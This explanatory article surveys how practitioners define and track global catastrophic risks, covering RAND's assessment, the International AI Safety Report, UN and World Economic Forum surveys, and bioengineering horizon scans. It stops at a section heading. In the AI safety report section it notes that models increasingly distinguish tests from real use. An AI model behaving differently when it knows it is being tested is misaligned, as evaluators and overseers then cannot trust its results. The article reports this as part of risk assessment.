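# Emerging trends in global catastrophic risk management and how practitioners track them

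## What a global catastrophic risk is and how the work of tracking is divided

A global catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that would seriously harm human civilisation worldwide. The usual examples are severe pandemics, nuclear war, large asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, abrupt climate change, and accidents or attacks involving new technologies such as engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence. An existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The people who manage these risks work in governments, companies, universities and foundations, and part of their job is to notice new or growing threats while there is still time to act.

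### Two terms with a loose boundary

Bostrom and Cirkovic, a philosopher and an astronomer, brought the term "global catastrophic risk" into wide use. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a volume of essays, they acknowledged that the term has no sharp definition and applied it loosely to any risk that might do "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". By their account, an earthquake that kills 10,000 people or costs $10 billion does not qualify, but an influenza pandemic that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion does, even if some region escapes it. They deliberately left the range in between vague because they saw no need yet for a precise cut-off. Readers have tended to simplify this. Baum (2009), in a review of the volume, gave the definition as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage.

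By that threshold, many events in history count as global catastrophes. Bostrom and Cirkovic's examples include the Black Death, the 1918 influenza, both world wars, the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China and the famine of the Great Leap Forward. Some later writers reserve the term for much larger events. Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing note for the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), use a threshold of 10 per cent of the world's population, concede that the figure is arbitrary, and mention researchers who would raise it to 25 per cent. Ten per cent is now about 800 million people, eighty times the 2008 figure. COVID-19, with an estimated 6 to 20 million deaths, probably counts as a global catastrophe by the 2008 threshold but falls short of the UN note's by a factor of about a hundred.

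The U.S. Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now part of Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code, defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The definition includes no numerical threshold. The act limits existential risk to the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction.

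That is narrower than the original sense. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which introduced the term, included any outcome that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A permanent worldwide tyranny would be an existential catastrophe on this definition, even with billions of people alive, but only a global catastrophe under the Act. A tyranny that lasted ten years would not be existential on either definition, because humanity could eventually recover from it. Both senses are in use, and *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, gives extinction as the more common one.

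Under the wider definition, then, the boundary depends on recovery, which nobody can observe before the event. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity might leave institutions standing, or it might set off wars and famines from which no society recovered. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a philosophical survey of the candidate definitions, Greaves (2023) asks, among other things, whether to judge a catastrophe by its actual outcome or by the prospects at the time. If civilisation collapsed and then rebuilt against long odds, the collapse would count as an existential catastrophe when judged by the prospects at the time, but not when judged by the outcome.

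The distinction between global catastrophic and existential risk changes little about what to watch as a threat approaches. Congress also treated the two together in the Act, under the term "global catastrophic and existential threats". The combined term is broader than either part because it includes less severe threats that could cause the systemic failure of critical infrastructure. The distinction does affect how long people can wait for evidence. Bostrom and Cirkovic point out that an existential disaster leaves nobody in a position to learn from it, so trial and error cannot be used.

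### Likelihood, consequence and the parts of a risk

Risk analysts usually define risk as a product, as Baum does:

risk = likelihood × consequence

An event with a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing a million people has an expected toll of 10,000 deaths a year. So does an event with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing a billion people, which is why a very unlikely catastrophe can still be a large risk. The two are very different to track, though. The first should happen about once a century, so people could learn its frequency by keeping records for long enough. The second should happen about once in 100,000 years, so its absence from the record is almost no evidence of how likely it is.

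Multiplying likelihood by consequence also hides which of the two has changed. A vaccine stockpile lowers the consequences of a pandemic without changing its likelihood, while a new laboratory technique may change only the likelihood. In the U.S. Code section *Report required*, Congress calls for separate expert estimates of the likelihood and consequences of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years.

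Disaster specialists divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. *Understanding disaster risk*, on the UN reference site PreventionWeb, defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause harm. Exposure is the situation of the people, buildings and other assets in the hazard's way, and vulnerability is whatever makes them more susceptible to damage. In an earthquake, the shaking is the hazard, the city on the fault line is the exposure, and the brittle masonry is the vulnerability. Bostrom and Cirkovic remark that if everyone lived in tents, the same earthquakes would do little damage.

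A risk can therefore grow while its hazard stays the same. A virus that circulates in bats becomes more dangerous when more people settle near the bats (exposure) or when hospitals have fewer spare beds (vulnerability), and a monitor who looks only at the virus will miss both changes. In *Disaster risk assessment* (2017), an entry in its official terminology, UNDRR asks assessors to examine hazard, exposure and vulnerability, along with people's capacity to cope. Research on global catastrophes was slow to adopt this approach. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field's publications, reports that early work treated large hazards one at a time, and that later critics found this too simple and wanted exposure, vulnerability and response analysed as well.

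### Why biotechnology and AI are harder to track than asteroids

Asteroid impacts are among the easiest catastrophic risks to estimate. Craters record past impacts and telescopes sample the objects now in orbit, which together constrain the probability fairly tightly. In an invented example from Bostrom and Cirkovic, good statistics over a long period show an average of one impact per thousand years with no trend, so the chance of an impact next year is about 0.1 per cent. Part of the asteroid risk reflects ignorance. There may be no large asteroid on a collision course, in which case every orbit that astronomers plot brings the estimated risk closer to zero. Bostrom and Cirkovic compare this with an unexplored cave that might contain a lion, which it makes sense to avoid even if it turns out to be empty.

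Biotechnology and AI have no such record. Bostrom and Cirkovic wrote that no rigorous scientific method exists for assigning a probability to a serious biological attack by terrorists within the next decade, and that analysts of such risks must rely largely on plausibility arguments, analogies and subjective judgement. They still argued for including these risks, because considering only what statistics can handle would mean ignoring many of the largest risks, and because they saw tractability as a matter of degree. The absence of the very worst outcomes from the historical record is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because nobody would be left to keep a record after human extinction.

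Measurements of human-made hazards become less reliable over time because people change their behaviour in response to being tracked, a problem astronomers don't face with asteroids. A would-be attacker who learns that one DNA supplier checks its orders can look for a supplier that doesn't. A state that runs a weapons programme hides it. An AI company that knows which tests its next model will face can train the model on similar tasks, on purpose or not, and the score then rises faster than the underlying ability. Trackers therefore have to keep changing how they measure these hazards.

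The risks also change at different speeds. The rate of large asteroid impacts is unlikely to change noticeably within a human lifetime, but AI developers release more capable models every few months, and a laboratory method can spread from specialists to ordinary laboratories within a few years. The Act requires its report once every ten years, which is adequate for asteroids and supervolcanoes, but a report on AI would be out of date soon after publication.

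### The steps of tracking

The work falls into seven steps.

| Step | What it produces | Who mostly does it |
|---|---|---|
| Assess | A periodic judgement of how likely and how severe each known hazard is, and which way it is moving | Government risk offices and the research bodies they hire |
| Scan | A shortlist of weak signals: early, ambiguous pieces of evidence that something may be changing | University centres, expert panels |
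| Measure | A series of readings of the same quantity, taken the same way each time | AI security institutes, AI developers, public-health laboratories |
| Record | A log of incidents and near misses (events that could have led to serious harm and did not) | Regulators, independent databases, developers |
| Forecast | A probability with a date attached, which someone can later score | Forecasters |
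| Rank | An order of priority among risks of very different kinds | Funders, governments |
| Act | A decision to fund, restrict, stockpile, delay or knowingly do nothing | Governments, developers, funders, insurers |

The order of these steps is more logical than chronological. Forecasters do not wait for record-keepers to finish, and a single alarming incident can prompt a government to act without any ranking. But each step depends on what others supply. The UN glossary *Disasters from A to Z*, on PreventionWeb, describes early warning as one integrated system of monitoring, forecasting, risk assessment, communication and preparedness. Such a system works well for cyclones, where practitioners know what to monitor, while scanning is for cases where they do not yet know.

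UNDRR and the International Science Council compiled a catalogue of 302 hazard profiles. Stauffer and colleagues used an expert survey with 254 responses, a literature review and expert consultations to identify ten of these hazards that could escalate into a global catastrophe, including deadly pandemics, nuclear agents and international armed conflict. AI could not be among the ten because the catalogue appeared to contain no AI hazards. The team added it separately, alongside climate change, as a process that could create or amplify other hazards. An assessment that relied only on the catalogue would have missed AI.

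An indicator is a quantity that people measure repeatedly because changes in it give information about a risk. A leading indicator changes before the harm occurs, and a lagging indicator changes after it. In an epidemic, the amount of virus in a city's sewage can rise before the hospitals fill, while deaths lag infections by weeks. For AI, the share of realistic hacking tasks that a model completes in a test is a leading indicator, and the number of break-ins that criminals have carried out with such models is a lagging one. The same quantity can be both, as with hospital admissions, which lag infections and lead deaths.

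Lagging indicators are more trustworthy because they count actual harm, but for a global catastrophe they arrive too late to be useful. Trackers therefore have to rely on leading indicators, which are hard to validate in this field. Economists can check whether building permits predict construction because they have watched many cycles of both, but no one can check whether a test score predicts a catastrophe that has never happened. Trackers can test the link on smaller events, such as ordinary outbreaks or minor AI incidents, and argue that it holds at larger scale. Much of the disagreement about emerging risks is over that argument.

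### Who does the work

Government risk offices have the widest remit. In the United States, the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk. They must consult sixteen other groups of officials, including those from the White House science office, NASA, the Geological Survey and the Treasury. RAND, a research organisation, produced the first assessment, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024).

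In AI, government security institutes, such as the United Kingdom's, test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers' own safety teams run similar tests earlier and with fuller access, and they can see how customers use a model after release. But these teams work for companies that want to sell the model, which is the main argument for having outside testers. The outside testers, however, depend on the companies for access.

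In the life sciences, public-health agencies watch for outbreaks, and non-profit biosecurity organisations concentrate on deliberate and accidental release. Some of these organisations promote synthesis screening, in which makers of custom DNA check what is ordered and who orders it. University centres do much of the scanning and most of the conceptual work. Forecasters supply probabilities, and the best known are superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate predictions on short-range questions. Philanthropic funders influence all of this by deciding which risks get researchers. Insurers have the most direct financial reason to estimate catastrophes well, but their methods rely on records of past losses. Bostrom and Cirkovic, who hoped insurers would read their work, noted that the profession is usually busy with more limited and imminent problems.

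The research community behind these practitioners is young and small. Jehn and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, for every document that mentions "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and found 3,437. After filtering these documents and grouping them by shared references, they counted about 10 for 2010 and more than 150 for 2023. The filtered set still contains false positives and papers that mention the terms only in passing, and it leaves out the much larger body of work on pandemics, nuclear weapons or climate that never uses them. The growth looks real, though, because a separate bibliography that researchers tagged by hand shows the same trend.

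The review also found that most of the work comes from the United States and the United Kingdom, and that a small group of authors wrote many of the articles. This matters particularly for scanning, since people with the same training and colleagues are likely to overlook the same things. The number of articles dipped in 2020, although scientific publishing as a whole did not. Papers on pandemics increased that year, while papers on every other catastrophic risk decreased or stayed level. Jehn and colleagues suggest that COVID-19 had drawn researchers away from other risks.

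## Periodic risk assessments and the trends they report

A periodic assessment covers the same list of risks at intervals, so that readers can compare one edition with the last. Most organisers use one of two methods. Some ask a small team to review the published evidence and write up every risk under the same headings. Others survey a thousand or more officials and specialists, who score every risk on the same scales, and then rank the risks by score. A review depends on published evidence, so it is weakest on new risks, which have little. A survey ranks every risk on the list, even those that most respondents know little about.

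### RAND's review of six threats

Willis and colleagues at RAND reviewed AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, rapid and severe climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes for the Department of Homeland Security. They ran structured keyword searches of research databases and asked the same questions about each threat: what the worst consequences would be, how likely it is (where that can be estimated), what drives the risk, how good the evidence is, and whether the risk will change over the next decade. They used only unclassified literature, so outsiders can check the review, but it leaves out whatever governments know privately about one another's weapons programmes.

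The team concluded that global catastrophic risk as a whole had been increasing and would probably go on increasing.

| Threat | Likelihood | Expected change over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Supervolcanoes | One supereruption in about 15,000 years | None |
| Asteroids and comets | One impact by a 3-kilometre object in about 10 million years | None, or a decrease |
| Climate change | Under 1 per cent for warming above 4°C | Increase |
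| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80 per cent | Increase |
| Pandemics | Strong evidence that natural pandemics will increase, little on accidental or deliberate ones | Increase |
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Increase of unknown size |

The supervolcano figure works out at about 0.2 per cent over 30 years, the period Congress asked about. Nobody could usefully add the nuclear figures to it. The U.S. Code still requires expert estimates of the cumulative risk from all threats. Congress made an exception for single-threat estimates that are not "reasonably feasible and credible", but not for the total. The RAND team's list of tasks includes the single-threat estimates and omits the total.

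Willis and colleagues give several reasons for this choice. AI has no historical record from which to estimate a probability, and they thought the evidence was also thin for supereruptions, which are rare and long past, and for extreme climate change, whose processes scientists understand poorly. They thought formal methods for eliciting probabilities from experts would probably fall short for the newest and least understood risks. They also argued that comparing such different processes mainly by probability would "submerge more information than it would reveal". Instead, they wrote what some researchers call storylines, which trace the chain of events from hazard to harm and mark which links scientists understand well or badly. Planners can use a storyline to see where they could intervene. But nobody can score it afterwards as they could a forecast, and the next edition will have little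 to compare with this one except words such as "increasing".

The assessment is somewhat unclear about whether AI risk is increasing. Its summary lists AI among the threats whose risk appears to be rising, but adds that nobody can determine the size of the change with any confidence. A table in the closing chapter also marks AI as increasing, but the text beside it counts only three rising hazards and treats AI separately as too uncertain to judge. The most consistent reading is that the team expected an increase but would not estimate its size.

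Willis and colleagues had several reasons for declining. They expected AI to act largely by making other catastrophes more likely, and the likelihood of a nuclear war, for example, is unknown even without AI. How much AI raises the risk also depends on how seriously people take safety, testing and regulation. Researchers had produced little evidence or rigorous modelling, but they had run opinion surveys. In a 2022 survey of 559 machine-learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI's long-run effect would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. The median was also 5 per cent in an identical 2016 survey and 2 per cent in a similar one in 2019. Willis and colleagues treated these numbers as a record of what researchers believe.

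They were less guarded about AI taking power from humans altogether, and wrote that there was no compelling evidence that this could occur within 30 years. That statement is weaker than it may appear, because they had already said that evidence of any kind was scarce. They make a related point in a footnote on their confidence ratings, which explains that low confidence in an estimate is not the same as low probability.

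The team expected the pandemic hazard to grow, because biotechnology is lowering the barriers to making a biological weapon and people are coming into more contact with animals and one another. But vaccines, detection and treatment are improving, and the report describes the change in overall risk as unclear.

### What Congress wanted next

Congress meant the assessment to lead to plans. The U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to add an annex to each Federal Interagency Operational Plan, which sets out how federal agencies would work together in a disaster. Each annex must contain a strategy for protecting civilians and meeting their basic needs after a catastrophe. Planners must assume that several levels of critical infrastructure are down, that state and local governments are barely working, and that the armed forces cannot help enough, perhaps because they are fighting.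 The head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency must lead an exercise to test the strategy within a year of the annex, and the Secretary must report to Congress within a year of the exercise.

Congress set a deadline of 23 December 2023 for the assessment but none for the annex. The deadlines for the exercise and the report on it run from the annex, so a department that never writes an annex can't miss them. As of October 2026 there is no obvious public trace of an annex, an exercise or a report, though agencies can do this kind of planning without publishing it. RAND's study appeared in 2024, after the assessment's deadline, and the next assessment is not due until the end of 2033.

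### A faster cycle for AI

AI has its own review, the *International AI Safety Report*, which has a much shorter cycle. Governments set it up after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and more than 100 independent experts contribute. Over 30 countries, along with the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, nominate members of a panel that comments on drafts, but the writers control the content. The report summarises evidence and does not make policy recommendations.

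The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. A year was judged too long to wait in this field, so two short "key updates" came out in October and November 2025, one on what new capabilities meant for risk and one on safeguards.

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues reported that general-purpose models had kept improving, most clearly in mathematics, programming and unsupervised work. Several developers had released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Models had also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which makes test results harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting early on thin evidence and waiting for better evidence that may come too late.

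Much of this new evidence comes from the developers' own testing, so the review can be only as complete as their disclosures. It is still much more than RAND's team had two years earlier, when they found almost nothing empirical to review. Most of the added evidence is about what models can do, though, and estimates of the likelihood of a catastrophe still rest on judgement.

### Two surveys of officials and specialists

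The United Nations published its second Global Risk Report on 15 September 2026, based on a survey of 1,300 people in 155 countries. The survey ran from 19 February to 24 April, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026). The respondents work in government, business, civil society, universities and international organisations. They assessed 28 political, technological, economic, environmental and societal risks. According to Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026), they rated how likely and severe each risk is, how soon it might occur and how ready multilateral institutions are to handle it.

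Press coverage concentrated on large-scale war, which rose from 21st to 5th in the ranking of imminence, meaning how soon respondents expect a risk to materialise. In importance it rose from 10th to 4th, according to a report in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, *대규모 전쟁 위험, 2년 새 ‘급등’…임박도 16계단 올라 5위* (2026). Some 36 per cent of respondents expected a significant share of humanity to feel the effects of a large-scale war within a year, and 76 per cent within seven years. A respondent might give this answer because they think a regional war could raise food prices on several continents, without expecting a new world war.

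*तिसऱ्या महायुद्धाची भीती वाढतेय; युद्धापेक्षाही जगासमोर कोणते मोठे संकट?* (2026), an article in the Indian newspaper Sakal, reports a ranking in which inaction on climate change remained first in importance, followed by misinformation and disinformation, then geopolitical tension. allAfrica (2026), however, opened its account with war at the top of the list of fears.

Concern about AI and other frontier technologies also rose. Segye Ilbo reports that the category ranked 12th in importance, up five places, while Sakal reports that it ranked 11th. It entered the top ten in Europe and North America. Respondents thought multilateral institutions were less prepared for technological risks than for any other group of risks. Of the 28 risks, AI ranked 24th for preparedness, cybersecurity breakdown 26th and geo-engineering disasters 27th.

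Pandemics and biological threats, by contrast, fell in the rankings, and by 2026 neither was in the top ten in any of the seven regions. allAfrica names Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean, and Sub-Saharan Africa as the regions that ranked them among the most pressing risks in 2024. The first edition, the United Nations' *UN Global Risk Report*, uses data from 2024. Its opening pages illustrate eleven risks, including a new pandemic, biorisks and AI, but not large-scale war.

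The UN also asked which risks contribute to others and identified 705 links, the strongest between geopolitical tension and large-scale war. Because 28 risks form only 378 pairs, the total must count A leading to B separately from B leading to A, which allows 756 possible links. Respondents as a group therefore connected nearly every risk to every other, and only the relative strength of the links is very informative.

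The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, the 21st edition, is a close comparison because its survey also reached more than 1,300 people from much the same professions. The Forum collected responses between 12 August and 22 September 2025, some six months before the UN did, and asked about 33 risks. It defines a global risk as anything that would harm a significant proportion of the world's economic output, population or natural resources, which is a much lower bar than global catastrophe. Most distinctively, the Forum asks respondents to consider risks over the current year, the next two years and the next ten.

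Those horizons produce very different rankings. For 2026, 18 per cent of respondents named geoeconomic confrontation (the use of sanctions, capital restrictions and supply chains as weapons), and 14 per cent named armed conflict between states. In the two-year ranking, extreme weather fell from 2nd to 4th, pollution from 6th to 9th and biodiversity loss by five places. Over ten years, extreme weather, biodiversity loss and critical change to Earth systems still took the top three places. According to a summary on breached.company, the adverse outcomes of AI ranked 30th over two years and 5th over ten, the largest such jump of any risk. Quoting only the two-year table would therefore understate respondents' concern about AI.

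### Whether surveys measure danger or attention

The UN report states that its rankings "measure perceptions of risk". Practitioners can partly test how closely those perceptions follow actual danger by comparing the surveys with reviews of evidence and by looking at which rankings changed.

Ranks can mislead because one risk can rise only if others fall. When war climbed from 21st to 5th in imminence, it pushed sixteen other risks down a place each, even if no respondent thought them less imminent. This effect does not explain why pandemics fell from 12th to 20th in importance, or why biorisks fell from 11th to 19th. War already ranked above both before it rose from 10th to 4th, and AI's rise to 12th can account for at most one place of each drop. According to the United Nations, these two risks fell more in perceived importance than any others, which it attributes to attention shifting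 six years after COVID-19.

The evidence had not shifted in the same way. Willis and colleagues found strong evidence that natural pandemics will increase. Fading memory of COVID-19 is a more natural explanation than better vaccines for the steepest fall among 28 risks within two years. Still, a respondent might reasonably reply that vaccines and detection have improved, and RAND's doubt about the overall trend is compatible with that view.

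Environmental risks give similar results. Willis and colleagues expected climate hazards to increase. In the World Economic Forum survey, every environmental risk fell in both the two-year ranking and its two-year severity score, so the decline is not just a result of other risks moving up. The same respondents ranked three environmental risks highest for the next ten years, so they apparently still considered the risks dangerous but less urgent.

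War is the strongest example in the surveys' favor, since respondents were probably reacting to real events, but the evidence review identified a related danger earlier. In 2024 Willis and colleagues described the nuclear hazard as rising, citing growing stockpiles, new weapons and the difficulty of reaching arms-control agreements, while respondents to that year's UN survey ranked war 21st in imminence. Nuclear hazard and war are different risks, and a single case proves little, but this one suggests that survey responses follow the news more than they anticipate it.

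A fall in a survey ranking is poor evidence that a risk has shrunk, though it can be good evidence about funding. allAfrica reported a UN warning that an environmental risk that slips in the rankings may only be less visible, and that issues with less attention often lose funding. Surveys are also more reliable when they ask officials about the institutions they work in. Respondents rated international institutions better at detecting risks and issuing warnings than at reducing risks, and 86 per cent called funding for risk reduction inadequate, though people who depend on that funding may be inclined to say so.

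### Different lists

An assessment can rate only the risks on its list. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) covers climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making and near-Earth asteroids. Specialists in each field describe the risk and how to address it, and all of them call for better global governance. Pandemics are not one of the five, although an engineered pathogen could fall under weapons of mass destruction. AI appears only in its military use, so the list has no obvious place for AI that helps someone make a pathogen or for an AI system that its developers cannot control.

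RAND's list shares four subjects with the foundation's but has pandemics and supervolcanoes instead of biodiversity. Expected harm cannot explain these choices, since the foundation includes asteroids and omits pandemics. COVID-19 killed millions within the past decade, while an asteroid large enough for global devastation strikes about once in 10 million years. Each list reflects the purposes and habits of the organization that wrote it. RAND took its six subjects from the Act, but narrowed "emerging technologies" to AI and covered synthetic biology under pandemics. Congress also asked for a comprehensive list of possible threats, however unlikely, which a study of six cannot supply.

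The surveys' lists are longer but include risks, such as a global financial crisis, that would rarely be catastrophes by researchers' thresholds. A broad list helps governments, which must plan for everything and keep similar national risk registers. It is less useful for tracking extreme cases, because a severe but ordinary disease outbreak and one that kills a tenth of humanity get the same category and rank.

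A fixed list lets readers compare editions, but it can miss new risks, as the UNDRR hazard catalogue seems to have done with AI. Willis and colleagues acknowledged that other catastrophic risks could emerge at any time and called for continued scanning to find them.

### Where the assessments agree

The assessments use different lists and methods, but they all report a growing risk of conflict between major powers. RAND's reviewers expected the nuclear hazard to increase, and respondents to both surveys ranked conflict higher than before or near the top. The two surveys are not fully independent evidence, since they reach similar people who follow the same news. Their agreement with RAND's review of published research is more persuasive, though that review covered only nuclear war.

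AI is also rising on most of these measures. The assessments agree on that direction but differ on the size and kind of risk. UN respondents ranked it higher than before, the Forum's respondents put it among the worst risks of the next decade, and Bengio and colleagues documented a year of growing capability. RAND's reviewers expected AI mainly to amplify war and disease. None of the assessments gives a probability based on more than opinion.

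Weak institutions are a common concern. Willis and colleagues named immature and uncoordinated governance as one of four factors that drive all six threats they assessed. The other three are technological change, stalled human development and the ways hazards trigger one another. Respondents to the UN survey thought joint action by governments was the most effective response to global risks, and they rated the multilateral system as poorly prepared for several of the risks that had risen most.

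The assessments disagree about pandemics. The review of evidence finds that the hazard is rising, the UN survey shows concern falling faster than for any other risk, and the Global Challenges Foundation does not list pandemics separately. A government that set its priorities from the UN ranking would give less attention to biological risk while RAND's evidence suggests that new techniques are making a deliberate pandemic easier to cause.

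## How expert panels scan for new risks

Horizon scanning is a structured search, by experts or software, for early signs of threats and opportunities that are not yet widely known. It is meant to find risks that a fixed list leaves out. The organisers usually publish a paragraph on each shortlisted issue, without probabilities. Conservation biologists have run a global scan every year since 2009, and a group centred on the University of Cambridge later applied their method to bioengineering.

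Most of these panels use some form of the Delphi technique, in which experts give their judgements anonymously, hear what the rest of the group thinks, and judge again. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague, and the second round lets people use what others know. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020) used a recent version called "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate" (IDEA) and described it in enough detail for others to repeat it.

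### Collecting and scoring issues

Six organisers recruited 38 participants and asked each for two to five issues that were "novel, plausible and high-impact". After merging duplicates, they had a long list of 83 issues.

The issues in a scan have to be about equally broad, or the broadest will rank highest because everyone can see something important in them. For an earlier scan, Wintle, Boehm and colleagues sent participants one topic written at five levels of breadth (*A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, 2017). Research that could be used for good or harm was too broad. A single symposium on pausing "gain-of-function" experiments, which give an organism new abilities, was too narrow. The changing regulation of such experiments was about right.

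Each participant then privately scores every issue's suitability with a single number, up to 1,000, that combines plausibility, impact and novelty. Participants also say whether they had heard of the issue before. Kemp and colleagues considered asking for three separate scores and an estimate of uncertainty, but decided that this would burden participants for little benefit and make the results harder to compare with the 2017 scan. The single score is a serious limitation for catastrophic risk, because a 700 can mean a likely nuisance or an unlikely disaster, and nobody can tell which from the score sheet.

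Some people score generously and some harshly, so the organisers put the scores on a common scale before combining them. The conservation team converts each person's scores to ranks and averages the ranks (Sutherland, Aveling and colleagues, 2014, *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014*). The bioengineering teams used z-scores. They subtracted a person's average from each of that person's scores, then divided by the person's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are.

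An invented example with three experts and four issues shows why this matters. One of the issues is gene drives, which are engineered genes that spread through a wild population. Each expert's ranking is in brackets.

| Issue | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Average score | Average rank | Average z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud laboratories that never ask what an order is for | 640 (1) | 400 (2) | 500 (2) | 513 | 1.67 | 0.65 |
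| Farm gene drives that cross borders | 620 (2) | 420 (1) | 300 (3) | 447 | 2.00 | 0.44 |
| New toxins designed with AI | 600 (3) | 360 (4) | 950 (1) | 637 | 2.67 | −0.09 |
| Vaccines grown in open fields | 580 (4) | 380 (3) | 50 (4) | 337 | 3.67 | −1.00 |

The plain average puts the toxins first only because of expert 3, whose scores run from 50 to 950 while the other two stay within 60 points. Ranks and z-scores both put the toxins third. The two methods can disagree because z-scores, unlike ranks, partly reflect how far ahead an expert placed a favourite.

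Suppose the organisers now drop the field-grown vaccines and hold a workshop on the other three issues. Expert 3 describes a new design tool that the others had not heard of. In the second scoring, experts 1 and 3 rank the toxins first and the cloud laboratories second, expert 2 does the reverse, and all three put gene drives last. The average ranks are 1.33 for the toxins, 1.67 for the cloud laboratories and 3 for gene drives. If the final list has room for only two issues, it leaves out gene drives, which came second in the first round. The result would be the same if expert 3 had been persuasive but had no new information.

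### What the workshop changes

The workshop's rules are meant to limit that kind of influence. Before the 2020 workshop, at least two "cynics" researched each of the 41 shortlisted issues. The person who had proposed an issue stayed silent until three others had spoken. The group discussed each issue for about ten minutes without seeking consensus, and then everyone scored it anonymously. Two participants also had a secret assignment to argue against the prevailing view.

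Of the final 20 issues after the second scoring, 11 had been outside the top 20 in the first round, as had four of the final top five. The shortlist held 41 issues, 21 of them outside the first-round top 20, so a second ranking unrelated to the first would have drawn about 10 of its 20 from that lower group. Kemp and colleagues took the change as a sign that deliberation had worked. It also means that the first scores barely predicted which shortlisted issues the panel would prefer after discussion, yet the organisers had used those scores to cut the long list in half without any discussion. Attendance explains some of the change too, since only 25 of the 38 participants came to the workshop.

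Data from the 2017 scan also suggest that first-round scores are noisy. Wintle and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement, and got 0.15. The typical correlation between two participants' rankings was 0.11. They called the agreement substantial, but its statistical significance means only that it was unlikely to be due to chance. Average rankings are much steadier than individual ones. Even with correlations this low, two panels of about twenty people drawn from the same population should produce average rankings that correlate at roughly 0.7. This is a good reason to use many scorers, although adding scorers does not correct a blind spot that the whole population shares.

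### The bioengineering lists of 2017 and 2020

| Scan | People who scored | Long list | Discussed | Final list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation, 2014 | 20 | 81 | 43 | 15 |
| Bioengineering, 2017 | 27 | 70 | 34 | 20 |
| Bioengineering, 2020 | 38, then 25 at the workshop | 83 | 41 | 20 |

The 2017 participants all worked in the United Kingdom or the United States, while the 2020 participants came from six continents and half of them were new. Both teams grouped their final 20 issues by whether they expected them to matter most within five years, in five to ten years, or later. Neither team ranked the issues, because the top scores were too close together.

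Kemp and colleagues put "access to biotechnology through outsourcing" in the first period. They were thinking of cloud laboratories, where robots carry out experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet, and they worried that such a laboratory might never ask why a customer wanted an experiment. Six years later, their forecast looks right in direction but somewhat early. Teran (2026) reports in *AIxBio Horizon Scan* that the American company Ginkgo Bioworks has turned itself into a cloud laboratory platform, and that OpenAI's GPT-5 designed 36,000 experiments and ran them there without step-by-step human direction. But experts told Teran that most cloud laboratories can still automate only particular workflows, not the range of tasks that a human researcher does.

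Protein design was also in the first period, and there the panel did better. In its 2020 list, the panel predicted that machine learning would make it possible to design proteins for a chosen function. By early 2026 researchers were using free software to design proteins that bind their targets about as tightly as therapeutic antibodies. The panel's more ambitious hope, a catalyst for any desired reaction, is still some way off, as designed enzymes often work less well than natural ones. The panel also warned that the same methods could produce new harmful agents. That concern has come up in the debate over a bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in February 2026 to make synthesis screening compulsory in the United States. Critics point out that comparing orders with known dangerous sequences may miss a harmful protein whose sequence is new.

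A third issue from the same group was the influence of philanthropy on research agendas. The Chan-Zuckerberg Biohub is a clear example, as it bought the protein-modelling company EvolutionaryScale and reorganised its research around AI. This issue was easier to predict, though, because philanthropic funding was already growing in 2020.

These tests are easy to pass. "Relevant within five years" has no precise meaning, so almost any progress in a field can count as a hit. Wintle and colleagues admitted that relevance was a "subjective and fuzzy measure".

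Panels can identify the right issue and still badly misjudge its timing. The 2017 panel listed platform technologies for pandemics, which are vaccine and diagnostic methods that developers can adapt quickly to a new disease. It put them in its most distant group, more than ten years away, but by May 2020 developers were adapting several to COVID-19. Of everything on the list, these technologies probably mattered most to a global catastrophe. The panel did better with human genome editing, which it placed within five years. In November 2018, a year after publication, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls whose genomes he had edited as embryos.

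Neither final list includes mirror life, a hypothetical kind of organism built from mirror-image molecules that biologists have since warned about. The 2017 panel came closest with xenobiology, the engineering of organisms with an unnatural biochemistry. Wintle and colleagues gave it as an example of an issue they had set aside as too improbable, too difficult or too far off, but acknowledged that those same qualities can make an issue a good candidate for a scan.

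### NTI's scans of AI and biology

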